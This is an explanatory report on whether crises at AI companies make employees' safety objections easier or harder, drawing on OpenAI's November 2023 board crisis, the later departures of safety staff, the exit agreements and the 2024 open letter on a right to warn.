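# Do crises at AI companies make internal safety dissent easier or harder?

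## What the question means and how it could be answered

People who build AI systems sometimes object that their employer is acting unsafely, for instance by releasing a model without testing it properly. Outsiders see little of how these companies work, so an objection from inside can be the earliest warning. It is unclear whether a crisis at the company makes later objections easier or harder to raise, and the best-known crisis so far, at OpenAI in November 2023, can be used to support either answer.

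On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The employees largely got what they demanded, and by 29 November Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, had reported Altman's formal return and a new three-member board.

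A year later, an engineer at the company who thinks the next model is being released too early could draw either of two lessons from the crisis. Colleagues overturned a decision by the organisation's highest authority in under a week, so the engineer might reasonably conclude that staff there can object to anything. But most of the directors who moved against Altman lost their seats, and nearly everyone in the office signed in support of him, so the engineer could just as well conclude that objecting to the leader is disloyal.

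### Who held power at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit (100 times the investment for the first round of investors), and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of the organisation's aims, came before their own financial stake.

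When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It also said that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. The board did not need investors' approval to dismiss him. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and according to the account Confino cites, its chief executive learned of the dismissal one minute before the public did.

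The staff were in the opposite position, with a great deal of money at stake and no formal say. Much of their pay came as "profit participation units", which vested evenly over four years. Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity* explains these as claims on a share of future profits. The units would pay out nothing if the company never made a profit, but in the meantime investors were willing to buy them from employees in organised sales. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* reports that one such sale implied a value for the company of roughly $27 billion. The sale pending when the board acted valued it at $86 billion, and The Information reported that this sale was back on track once Altman returned.

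OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the business had become a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, staff and investors now hold ordinary stock.

### Voice, silence and exit

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly despite losing business to competition from trucks. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the ones who switched to trucks.

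Loyalty slows this drain. A member with some attachment to the organisation puts off leaving, hopes for better, and meanwhile argues. Loyalty can therefore strengthen voice by keeping the most likely critics from leaving. But Hirschman argued that a member's objections carry weight partly because the member could still leave, so a loyal member who would never leave is easy to ignore.

Hirschman's scheme fits employees a little awkwardly. He treated exit as easy unless loyalty got in the way, which is reasonable for someone choosing whether to ship goods by train or truck. But an engineer whose equity vests over four years gives up a lot by leaving in the second. That engineer may stay for the money, and there is no reason to think this makes people more inclined to argue. It also matters what employees are loyal to. Someone devoted to OpenAI's founding aim of safe AI has a motive to speak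 when the company departs from it, while someone devoted to the chief executive may have a motive to keep quiet about the same departure.

In this report, voice means raising a concern or proposal with someone who has the power to act on it. Silence means having a concern and withholding it. Exit means leaving the organisation, with or without objecting first. Safety dissent means a member's objection that the organisation's conduct or product is unsafe. Unlike voice, it need not be addressed to someone who can act on it, so an objection made in a newspaper counts. The staff letter of November 2023 was voice on a huge scale, backed by a threat of exit, but it was not safety dissent because its demand was about who should run the company.

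Employees often stay silent even when there has been no crisis. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and 34 could recall a time when they felt unable to raise something important with a boss. The interviewees were part-time business students at one American university, so the exact proportion should not be given much weight. Their reasons for staying silent are more useful. The most common was fear of being given a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), followed by fear of damaging working relationships (27.5%), a belief that speaking up would be futile (25%) and fear of retaliation (22.5%).

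Some of those reasons concern harm to the speaker, such as being labelled, losing relationships or facing retaliation. Another is futility, the belief that speaking up would be pointless even if it were safe. Elizabeth Morrison returned to futility with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan in a laboratory experiment and two surveys. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports their finding that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. A crisis could easily affect the two kinds of reason in opposite ways, making staff feel more powerful while making it more dangerous for any one of them to disagree with the rest.

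Milliken and colleagues also noticed how people had learned to keep quiet. Some had spoken up and suffered for it, while others had only seen or heard about a colleague's experience. If the same is true at AI companies, the treatment of one prominent objector could affect whether hundreds of other employees ever speak up.

### Three kinds of crisis

"Crisis" covers events that have little in common from the point of view of someone with a safety worry.

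A leadership crisis is a struggle over who runs the organisation, in which members have to take sides. Afterwards everybody knows roughly who won and who lost, and a technical objection can look like a continuation of the fight. The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI was of this kind. A disagreement about safety may have been part of it, since The New York Times, as relayed by Confino, reported that one of the directors, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, worried that Altman was bringing technology to market too fast. But no accident had occurred, and the staff had to decide whether they wanted Altman back.

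A safety crisis is an accident or incident that shows that the organisation's safety practices have failed. It can make dissent easier, because people who warned of the problem can cite it as evidence and people who kept quiet have a reason to regret their silence. It can also make dissent harder, because lawyers get involved, managers look for someone to blame, and a court may read written warnings.

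An outside threat comes from a government, a rival or another outsider, or from an external shock such as a collapse in the organisation's market. Members may unite in response, and criticism can begin to look like help for the enemy. According to the "threat rigidity" hypothesis, threatened groups take in less information and give their leaders more control over decisions.

One event can be more than one of these types of crisis. An accident can bring down a chief executive, and a government can use it as grounds for an attack. It still helps to separate the types when comparing cases, because we could infer very little about what follows a failed coup from a finding that accidents make employees speak more freely.

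### Four outcomes, and the trouble with counting

"Easier or harder" also covers four separate things: whether people form a concern, whether they voice it inside the company, whether they take it outside, and whether anyone heeds it. A crisis could change any one of these without changing the others.

Safety dissent can decline because a smaller share of employees have concerns to raise. The company may have fixed what worried them, the worried employees may have left, or the company may have doubled in size by hiring people who never shared the worry. In each case, objections per employee would fall without anyone feeling new pressure to keep quiet.

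Staff mostly voice dissent inside the company in meetings and internal messages, which outsiders cannot see unless documents leak or someone testifies. Dissent expressed to journalists, regulators or in open letters is far easier to observe, but fairly easy to misread. A burst of public objections might mean that staff have grown bolder, or it might equally mean that managers have stopped listening and the objectors have given up on them.

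Hirschman's framework is less helpful on whether dissent is heeded. *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay marking his book's fiftieth anniversary, remarks that he assumed firms and governments would take notice of what people told them. The book does describe one exception, in which officials under President Lyndon Johnson opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house doubters. They could speak freely, but everyone knew in advance what they would say, and the policy continued. A measure of only whether people spoke up would rate that administration quite well.

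Since public objections are the thing outsiders can see, it is tempting to count them before and after a crisis and compare. The count is a product of three numbers:

objectors = staff × share who are concerned × share of the concerned who speak

In this invented example, a company has 770 staff before a crisis. Of these, 10% (77 people) have a serious safety concern, and 30% of those (about 23) speak up. After the crisis it has 1,700 staff, of whom 3% (51 people) are concerned, and 45% of those (again about 23) speak up. The number of objectors is the same, but a smaller share of staff are concerned and a larger share of concerned staff speak up. In the last column below, also invented, the number of objectors is the same because a larger share of staff are concerned but a smaller share of them speak up.

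| Invented figures | Before | After: fewer concerned, readier to speak | After: more concerned, less ready to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 770 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Share concerned | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| Concerned staff | 77 | 51 | 153 |
| Share of the concerned who speak | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| Objectors | 23 | 23 | 23 |

In the last column, 130 people have a serious worry they haven't raised, up from 54 before the crisis, but an outsider counting objections would see no change. Dividing by headcount would also mislead, because objectors fall from about 3% of staff to about 1.4% in both versions. That makes dissent look harder, even though concerned staff in the first version have become more willing to speak up.

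Even the rise from 30% to 45% in the share of concerned people who speak up could occur without anyone becoming more willing to speak. Suppose that 23 of 77 concerned people spoke up before the crisis, and that 26 of the 54 who were silent then leave or stop worrying. If the same 23 go on speaking, they make up 45% of the 51 concerned people who remain. Researchers would have to follow the same individuals through the crisis to tell this apart from a real change in willingness.

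### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that if staff get their way in a crisis, they will be bolder afterwards. They have learned that the company cannot run without them and that its leaders know this. From organising, they also know who will sign a letter, how fast one can circulate, and that a threat to leave together works. One of the main reasons for keeping quiet was that speaking up seemed futile, and that reason should now be weaker. Managers who remember how close the company came to losing its staff should be quicker to listen. If this is right, a larger share of the people with safety concerns will speak up after the crisis than before, more of them will do so inside the company, and they will get more of what they ask for.

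The rival prediction is that the crisis makes dissent harder, because the staff used their power to bring back a leader. Employees who have just risked their jobs for one person have publicly tied their judgement to that person's. Someone who later says that the leader is taking unacceptable risks implies that colleagues may have backed the wrong side, and can expect to be labelled and shunned for it. A lone objector also lacks the power the staff had together, since a company can replace one employee who threatens to resign more easily than 700. If this is right, most concerned employees will keep quiet or leave. Those who do object will tend to do so from outside the company, often after leaving, and the company will find it easier to dismiss them as disaffected.

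A crisis could embolden employees in some ways and discourage them in others. The same staff could become bolder about pay or board membership but more timid about safety. Long-serving employees who took part in the revolt could feel safe from retaliation while new recruits do not.

### What would settle it

A good test would confidentially survey the staff of several AI companies at regular intervals, asking whether they have safety concerns, whether they raised them, with whom, and what happened. If one of the companies then had a crisis, researchers could compare the same people's answers before and after it, and compare those answers with the answers of staff at companies that had no crisis. The second comparison is needed because the whole industry also grows, changes its products and competes harder over any given year. No published study has done this.

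Outside reviewers could supply part of the evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent parties check whether an AI company is following its own published safety rules, with staff interviews as one possible source of information. They note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management. If so, the difference between what reviewers hear and what managers have heard would be a rough measure of how much employees keep from managers, and a company that commissioned a review every year could track changes in it. Homewood and colleagues also list self-censorship among the obstacles. A crisis might well make it worse, because an employee who no longer trusts the company may not trust a reviewer the company pays either.

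Without such data, the evidence has to come from what people at AI companies have said and done in public, and from better-documented settings elsewhere. Experimenters can put a group under threat and observe what its members do with awkward information, though their subjects risk very little. After fatal accidents at NASA and Boeing, investigators took testimony and published internal messages of a kind that AI companies seldom release. Some military purges and defeats happened long enough ago that historians have studied them in the archives. Political parties hold open leadership contests, and parliamentary voting records show later rebellions. The stakes differ a good deal across these settings, since a Soviet officer who spoke out in 1938 risked more than an AI company employee who might lose unvested profit units.

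## OpenAI, November 2023: why almost everyone signed

About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Several signers have since explained why, some of them under oath, and a few had serious complaints about Altman at the time. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that almost nobody at the company doubted him, or that an employee who later accused him of neglecting safety would be nearly alone.

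### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. They also fired Altman as chief executive and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as his interim replacement. Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

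Altman's supporters organised quickly. Brockman told Farnam Street that a backup company called "Phoenix" took shape at Altman's house the next morning. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. The directors held out. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. The staff letter spread on Monday. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

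The directors had a stronger case against Altman than most employees knew. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Lawyers questioned him about it in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions about his conduct] disappear". He showed it to nobody else at the company before sending it, except possibly Murati.

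Some of the board's complaints concerned safety. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The memo also had weaknesses, since most of its screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever didn't check her claims with several of the people named in it. The staff signed that Monday without having seen the evidence against Altman, so they had no chance to weigh any of this.

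### What the staff signed

The signers wanted every director to resign, two new lead independent directors to join the board, and Altman and Brockman to return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them telling the directors "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft, then said more firmly that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

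The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported over 500 that morning, including those of Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* gives the highest figure, 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day, which leaves 23 who had not signed.

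Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms invested in OpenAI had helped the staff draft the letter.

### Why they signed

Many employees liked Altman and said so. Hundreds posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) quotes an AI researcher at the company who wrote that everyone was united and that "This is not a civil war." There is no reason to think these employees were pretending, but their colleagues and possible future boss could read what they posted, so the posts have the same limitation as the signatures.

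Others were angry at the board, whether or not they liked Altman. The directors had dismissed a successful chief executive and wouldn't say what he had done. They also handled the following days badly. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, which put the mission ahead of profits, and Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true. But employees who had just lost their chief executive without explanation were unlikely to take it that way, and the signers quoted the remark in their letter to the board. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

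Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Their pending share sale, at an $86 billion valuation, was due to end at the beginning of December. The investors had not yet wired the money, and Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Business Insider later interviewed current and former staff, who said, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, that base salaries typically started at $300,000, with an equity package worth $2 million over four years. That equity comes to about $500,000 a year, well above the base salary. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one interviewee who called Altman "not the best CEO" but pointed out that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

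Some signers, including people worried about safety, were trying to save the organisation. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. She said she signed only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Sutskever gave a similar reason at the same trial, saying that the company would have been destroyed if he hadn't backed Altman's return. Observer reports that he called the move a "Hail Mary". He still defended Altman's dismissal, on the grounds that executives need correct information to achieve anything ambitious, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

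At least three signers, including Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots, had grave reservations about Altman or the company's direction. A signature was therefore not a declaration of trust. These cases don't show how common such reservations were, because Musk's lawyers wanted witnesses who would criticize Altman. Musk lost the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Sutskever also had a financial interest. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though he testified that in November 2023 he wasn't worried about losing his equity.

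The evidence of pressure is thinner but comes from several sources. Some of the employees in the Business Insider report said they felt pushed to sign. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she was on the losing side. If the calls took place, the employees would have known what the two men wanted them to do.

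Employees who didn't sign could feel exposed even if nobody threatened them. The letter was on an internal message board, *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future* (2023) reported. Once several hundred people had signed, those who hadn't were few enough that Altman or his allies could identify them if he came back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, was one of the few who never signed. He says that before OpenAI later dismissed him, a lawyer asked whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. This is only his account, and it doesn't establish that not signing hurt him, but it suggests that someone at the company still cared months later about which side employees had taken.

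### Was the threat a bluff?

A former employee told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Current staff said much the same. None of them wanted to work at Microsoft, which one called the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and they doubted it would cover the equity they would give up.

The people saying this were anonymous and already knew they had won, so it was easy for them to sound relaxed. The threat to leave was probably more real on the Monday than it looked afterwards. If the share sale could not go ahead without Altman, staying under the old board would also have cost employees much of their equity, and leaving would have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. The board was reportedly prepared to find out how many would go, but it gave way first, so nobody knows.

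A bluff like this also works only if many people sign, since no board could replace 700 people at once. Employees who didn't intend to move to Microsoft therefore had good reason to sign and to urge colleagues to do the same. That might explain some of the pressure, even if nobody set out to punish dissenters.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly expressing a view you don't hold because of the rewards or penalties you expect. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, people deciding what to say in public weigh what they would gain if their side prevailed, how others will treat them for saying it, and the discomfort of being dishonest. In a large group the first factor hardly matters, because one more voice won't change the result. If the first 739 signatures on the OpenAI letter didn't bring Altman back, the 740th wouldn't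 either. Someone deciding at that stage whether to sign was mostly weighing their honest opinion against their standing with colleagues.

A signature counts as falsification if the employee would have voted against Altman's return in a secret ballot but signed because they were afraid of Altman, their manager or their colleagues. Signing out of self-interest doesn't always meet that test. An employee who thought Altman was a mediocre chief executive but wanted the share sale to go through would have voted for his return. So would Campbell, given what she believed the alternative to be. Both wanted what the letter demanded, even if they didn't admire Altman.

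### How a few hundred signatures can bring in the rest

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes a model of how people join crowds. In the model, everyone has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before they will. His example is a hundred people standing in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the next person, and eventually all hundred are rioting.

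Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stays the same. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot consists of one person. In general, if F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, a riot of n people grows to F(n), and it stops growing when F(n) = n. F(1) is 2 with the original thresholds, so a second person joins and the riot continues, but after the change F(1) is 1, so the riot stops at one person.

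The members of the two crowds are willing to do almost the same things, yet a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as one vandal among law-abiding bystanders. Anyone who infers the attitudes of a crowd's members from its size can therefore be badly wrong.

At OpenAI, an employee with a threshold of 400 would never have started the letter but would have signed once it had 505 names. At that point 265 people had not signed, and 242 of them (91%) did so by the end of the day. These later signatures don't establish a cascade, because quite a few of the 265 may have been asleep. Shontell reported the figure of over 500 before nine in the morning in San Francisco, after a weekend of late-night negotiations. A high threshold doesn't prove insincerity either, since a sincere supporter might wait until there were enough names for the threat to work.

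Signing probably went from being the riskier choice to the safer one during the day. The first people to sign were defying a board that had just dismissed its chief executive. By the end, those who signed were joining nearly all of their colleagues, many of the executives and quite possibly their next boss.

### How many really supported him?

Suppose that everyone who privately wanted Altman back signed, and call their share of the staff p. Call everybody else a sceptic, and let q be the chance that a sceptic signed anyway. Then the share of staff who signed is

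p + (1 − p) × q = 0.97

which rearranges to

p = (0.97 − q) / (1 − q)

If no sceptic signed, the 23 people who held out were the only sceptics, and private support was 97%. If nine out of ten sceptics signed, those 23 were the remaining tenth, so there were about 230 sceptics and private support was 70%.

| Chance that a sceptic signed | Number of sceptics | Private support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 97% |
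| 0.50 | 46 | 94% |
| 0.80 | 115 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 230 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 460 | 40% |

Moderate pressure to sign makes little difference to the estimate of support. Even if half the sceptics signed, support was still 94%. But the estimate drops by 30 points as the share of sceptics who signed rises from 90% to 95%. The 747 signatures are compatible with near-unanimous support and also with a company in which most people would rather Altman had stayed away.

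The estimate is just as fragile in the other direction, because some supporters must have missed the letter or refused to sign it. They might have been on leave, for example, or disliked the wording. Aschenbrenner has said that he agreed the board should resign and objected to details of the letter. If 2% of supporters didn't sign for reasons like these, the formula becomes

p = (0.97 − q) / (0.98 − q)

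Assuming that some 14 of the non-signers were on holiday raises the estimate of private support from 70% to 87.5% if nine out of ten sceptics signed. If 95% of sceptics signed, the estimate rises from 40% to 67%.

Nobody has measured q, so any preference among the rows of the table is a judgement. Sceptics here are only the people who would have voted against Altman's return in a secret ballot, so those who signed to save their equity or to avoid Microsoft count as supporters. That makes the bottom row look unlikely, because it requires nineteen out of twenty sceptics to have signed out of fear or to please others while rival companies were openly trying to hire them. A large majority probably did want him back that Monday. The number who trusted him could be much lower, since the share sale and the risk of collapse gave people who distrusted him good reasons to want him back too.

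### A revolt that had powerful friends

The letter was an unusual act of defiance, even if some signers had hidden doubts. Hundreds of employees told OpenAI's board, with their names attached, that it was unfit for its job, before anyone knew who would win. Even if the first 500 were following a crowd, they had to form that crowd themselves. On this reading, the revolt should have left the staff bolder, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't later use the same skills to stop an unsafe release.

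The staff who signed had a lot of help. Most of the executives were with them, and investors were exploring legal action against the board. Microsoft had promised every employee a job, and the chief executive of Salesforce was publicly offering to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. These offers made it easier to leave, which, as Albert Hirschman argued, gives objections more weight. An engineer who wants to delay a product for further safety tests would have few of these allies. Investors and executives would often prefer to ship the product, and colleagues with shares to sell might agree with them. The crisis showed that OpenAI's staff could overrule the board when their interests matched those of investors, but it didn't test whether they could do so when those interests conflicted with safety.

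The letter also affected what employees could know about one another's views. If there were 230 sceptics, each saw that only 23 people had not signed, and could easily have concluded that hardly anyone shared their doubts. Kuran argued that such errors help keep people quiet, and he used them to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even many participants.

Even Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI and worked there every day, misjudged opinion among the staff. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. If the chief scientist, who had a seat on the board, felt he had to wait that long, it was already difficult to dissent from the chief executive before anyone had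 signed anything.

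## OpenAI after Altman's return: objections, departures and new rules

After Sam Altman returned, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why the old directors had dismissed him. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its powers, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development.

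That last finding probably made it harder for employees to cite the crisis as a warning about safety. It is also narrower than it sounds, because a complaint about lost trust can also be about safety. According to Hagey, Altman had misinformed the directors about what a safety committee had approved, which could reasonably count as either. OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't see how the firm assessed that complaint.

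Along with the findings, the board announced three new directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony executive and the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. It also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which OpenAI says it introduced that April. The hotline gave staff a new way to raise safety concerns, but most of the directors likeliest to act on them had left.

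### The safety researchers leave

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, and Jan Leike left within days. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Sutskever's farewell was friendly, but Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that his team had recently struggled to get enough computing power. He had therefore raised his concerns inside the company before making them public when he left. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, which cites Fortune, the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. When she resigned, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger also complained that products were coming before safety,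 according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

OpenAI responded by setting up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on all its projects. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman led the committee at first. His leadership would not have done much to reassure employees who thought he was taking too many risks.

The best-known figure for the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 of them remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The estimate is one former employee's, and Kokotajlo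 couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

Losing 14 people out of 30 in about eight months sounds bad, but people leave AI companies all the time. For a rough comparison, The Obsolete Newsletter looked up 29 OpenAI authors of papers from 2019 and 2020, and found that only five still worked there in late 2024. If the same fraction stayed each year for five years, that fraction was

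(5/29)^(1/5) ≈ 0.70

so about 30% left each year. At that rate, about six of the 30 safety staff would have left in eight months, which is less than half of Kokotajlo's figure. The comparison is crude, because the sample is tiny and may count some authors twice. It also includes several people who left together to found the rival company Anthropic, but that should make the normal rate look too high, if anything. The departures of 2024 do seem to have been unusually fast.

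Kokotajlo thought that people were "sort of individually giving up". This resembles the sense of futility that keeps many employees silent, but these employees left instead. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The term usually describes people who keep quiet because they saw what happened to someone who spoke, but Kokotajlo was partly complaining that the company held back papers by researchers who were willing to speak.

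Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, made a milder version of the same complaint when he left in October 2024 after six years at the company. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much". He had already told executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do. OpenAI split up his team and moved its members elsewhere.

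Brundage's farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduces, is some of the better evidence of what it was like to object inside OpenAI at the time. Colleagues had told him they appreciated his willingness to raise concerns. He took this to mean that they thought speaking up had bad consequences and that only some people could do it. He told them that people nearly always overestimate how bad the consequences will be, and that they had an obligation to speak.

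Brundage may have been right about the consequences of speaking up. But he was senior and about to leave, and his experience might not have been much of a guide for a new engineer. People also decide whether to speak based on what they expect to happen to them, and by his account some of his colleagues expected speaking up to go badly.

### The exit agreements

Former employees had a contractual reason to say little in public. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing people who left to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

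OpenAI used equity to put pressure on departing employees. People who leave a technology company normally keep their vested equity, but OpenAI's papers required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the company gave people only seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI said he could keep his units but threatened instead to stop him from selling them in company-organised sales, which could have made the units almost useless to him.

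Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared details with Vox reporter Kelsey Piper. Altman apologised the day after her first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such provisions and bore his signature, though that doesn't prove he had read them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

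Current employees were also complaining by this point, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

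The objectors won quickly and almost completely, but their cause was unusually popular because every employee with equity would face the same terms on leaving, including those with no interest in AI safety. Like the staff letter of November 2023, the demand protected employees' own money.

OpenAI introduced the provision four years before the board dismissed Altman, so the crisis did not cause it. But the provision makes it hard to compare public criticism before and after the crisis. Someone who left in 2021 with a serious worry may have signed away the right to mention it, which people leaving in June 2024 did not have to do. Public criticism could therefore have risen in 2024 because more former employees were free to speak, even if none had become more willing to take risks.

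### Objections taken outside

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former employees. The other two signers came from Google DeepMind. One of them, Neel Nanda, was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name.

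The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They wanted companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it did not expose trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

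Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times concerned Microsoft, which some employees suspected of putting an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer also wrote that most OpenAI staff seemed content. The signers replied that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. That may well be true, but it left readers little way to judge how serious the hidden problems were.

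The four anonymous signatures are limited evidence of a change since the staff letter seven months earlier, which more than 700 employees signed. Those employees were protected by their numbers and expected Altman to return as their boss, while the four were criticising him and had neither advantage. Hilton credited OpenAI for dropping the ban on criticism but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

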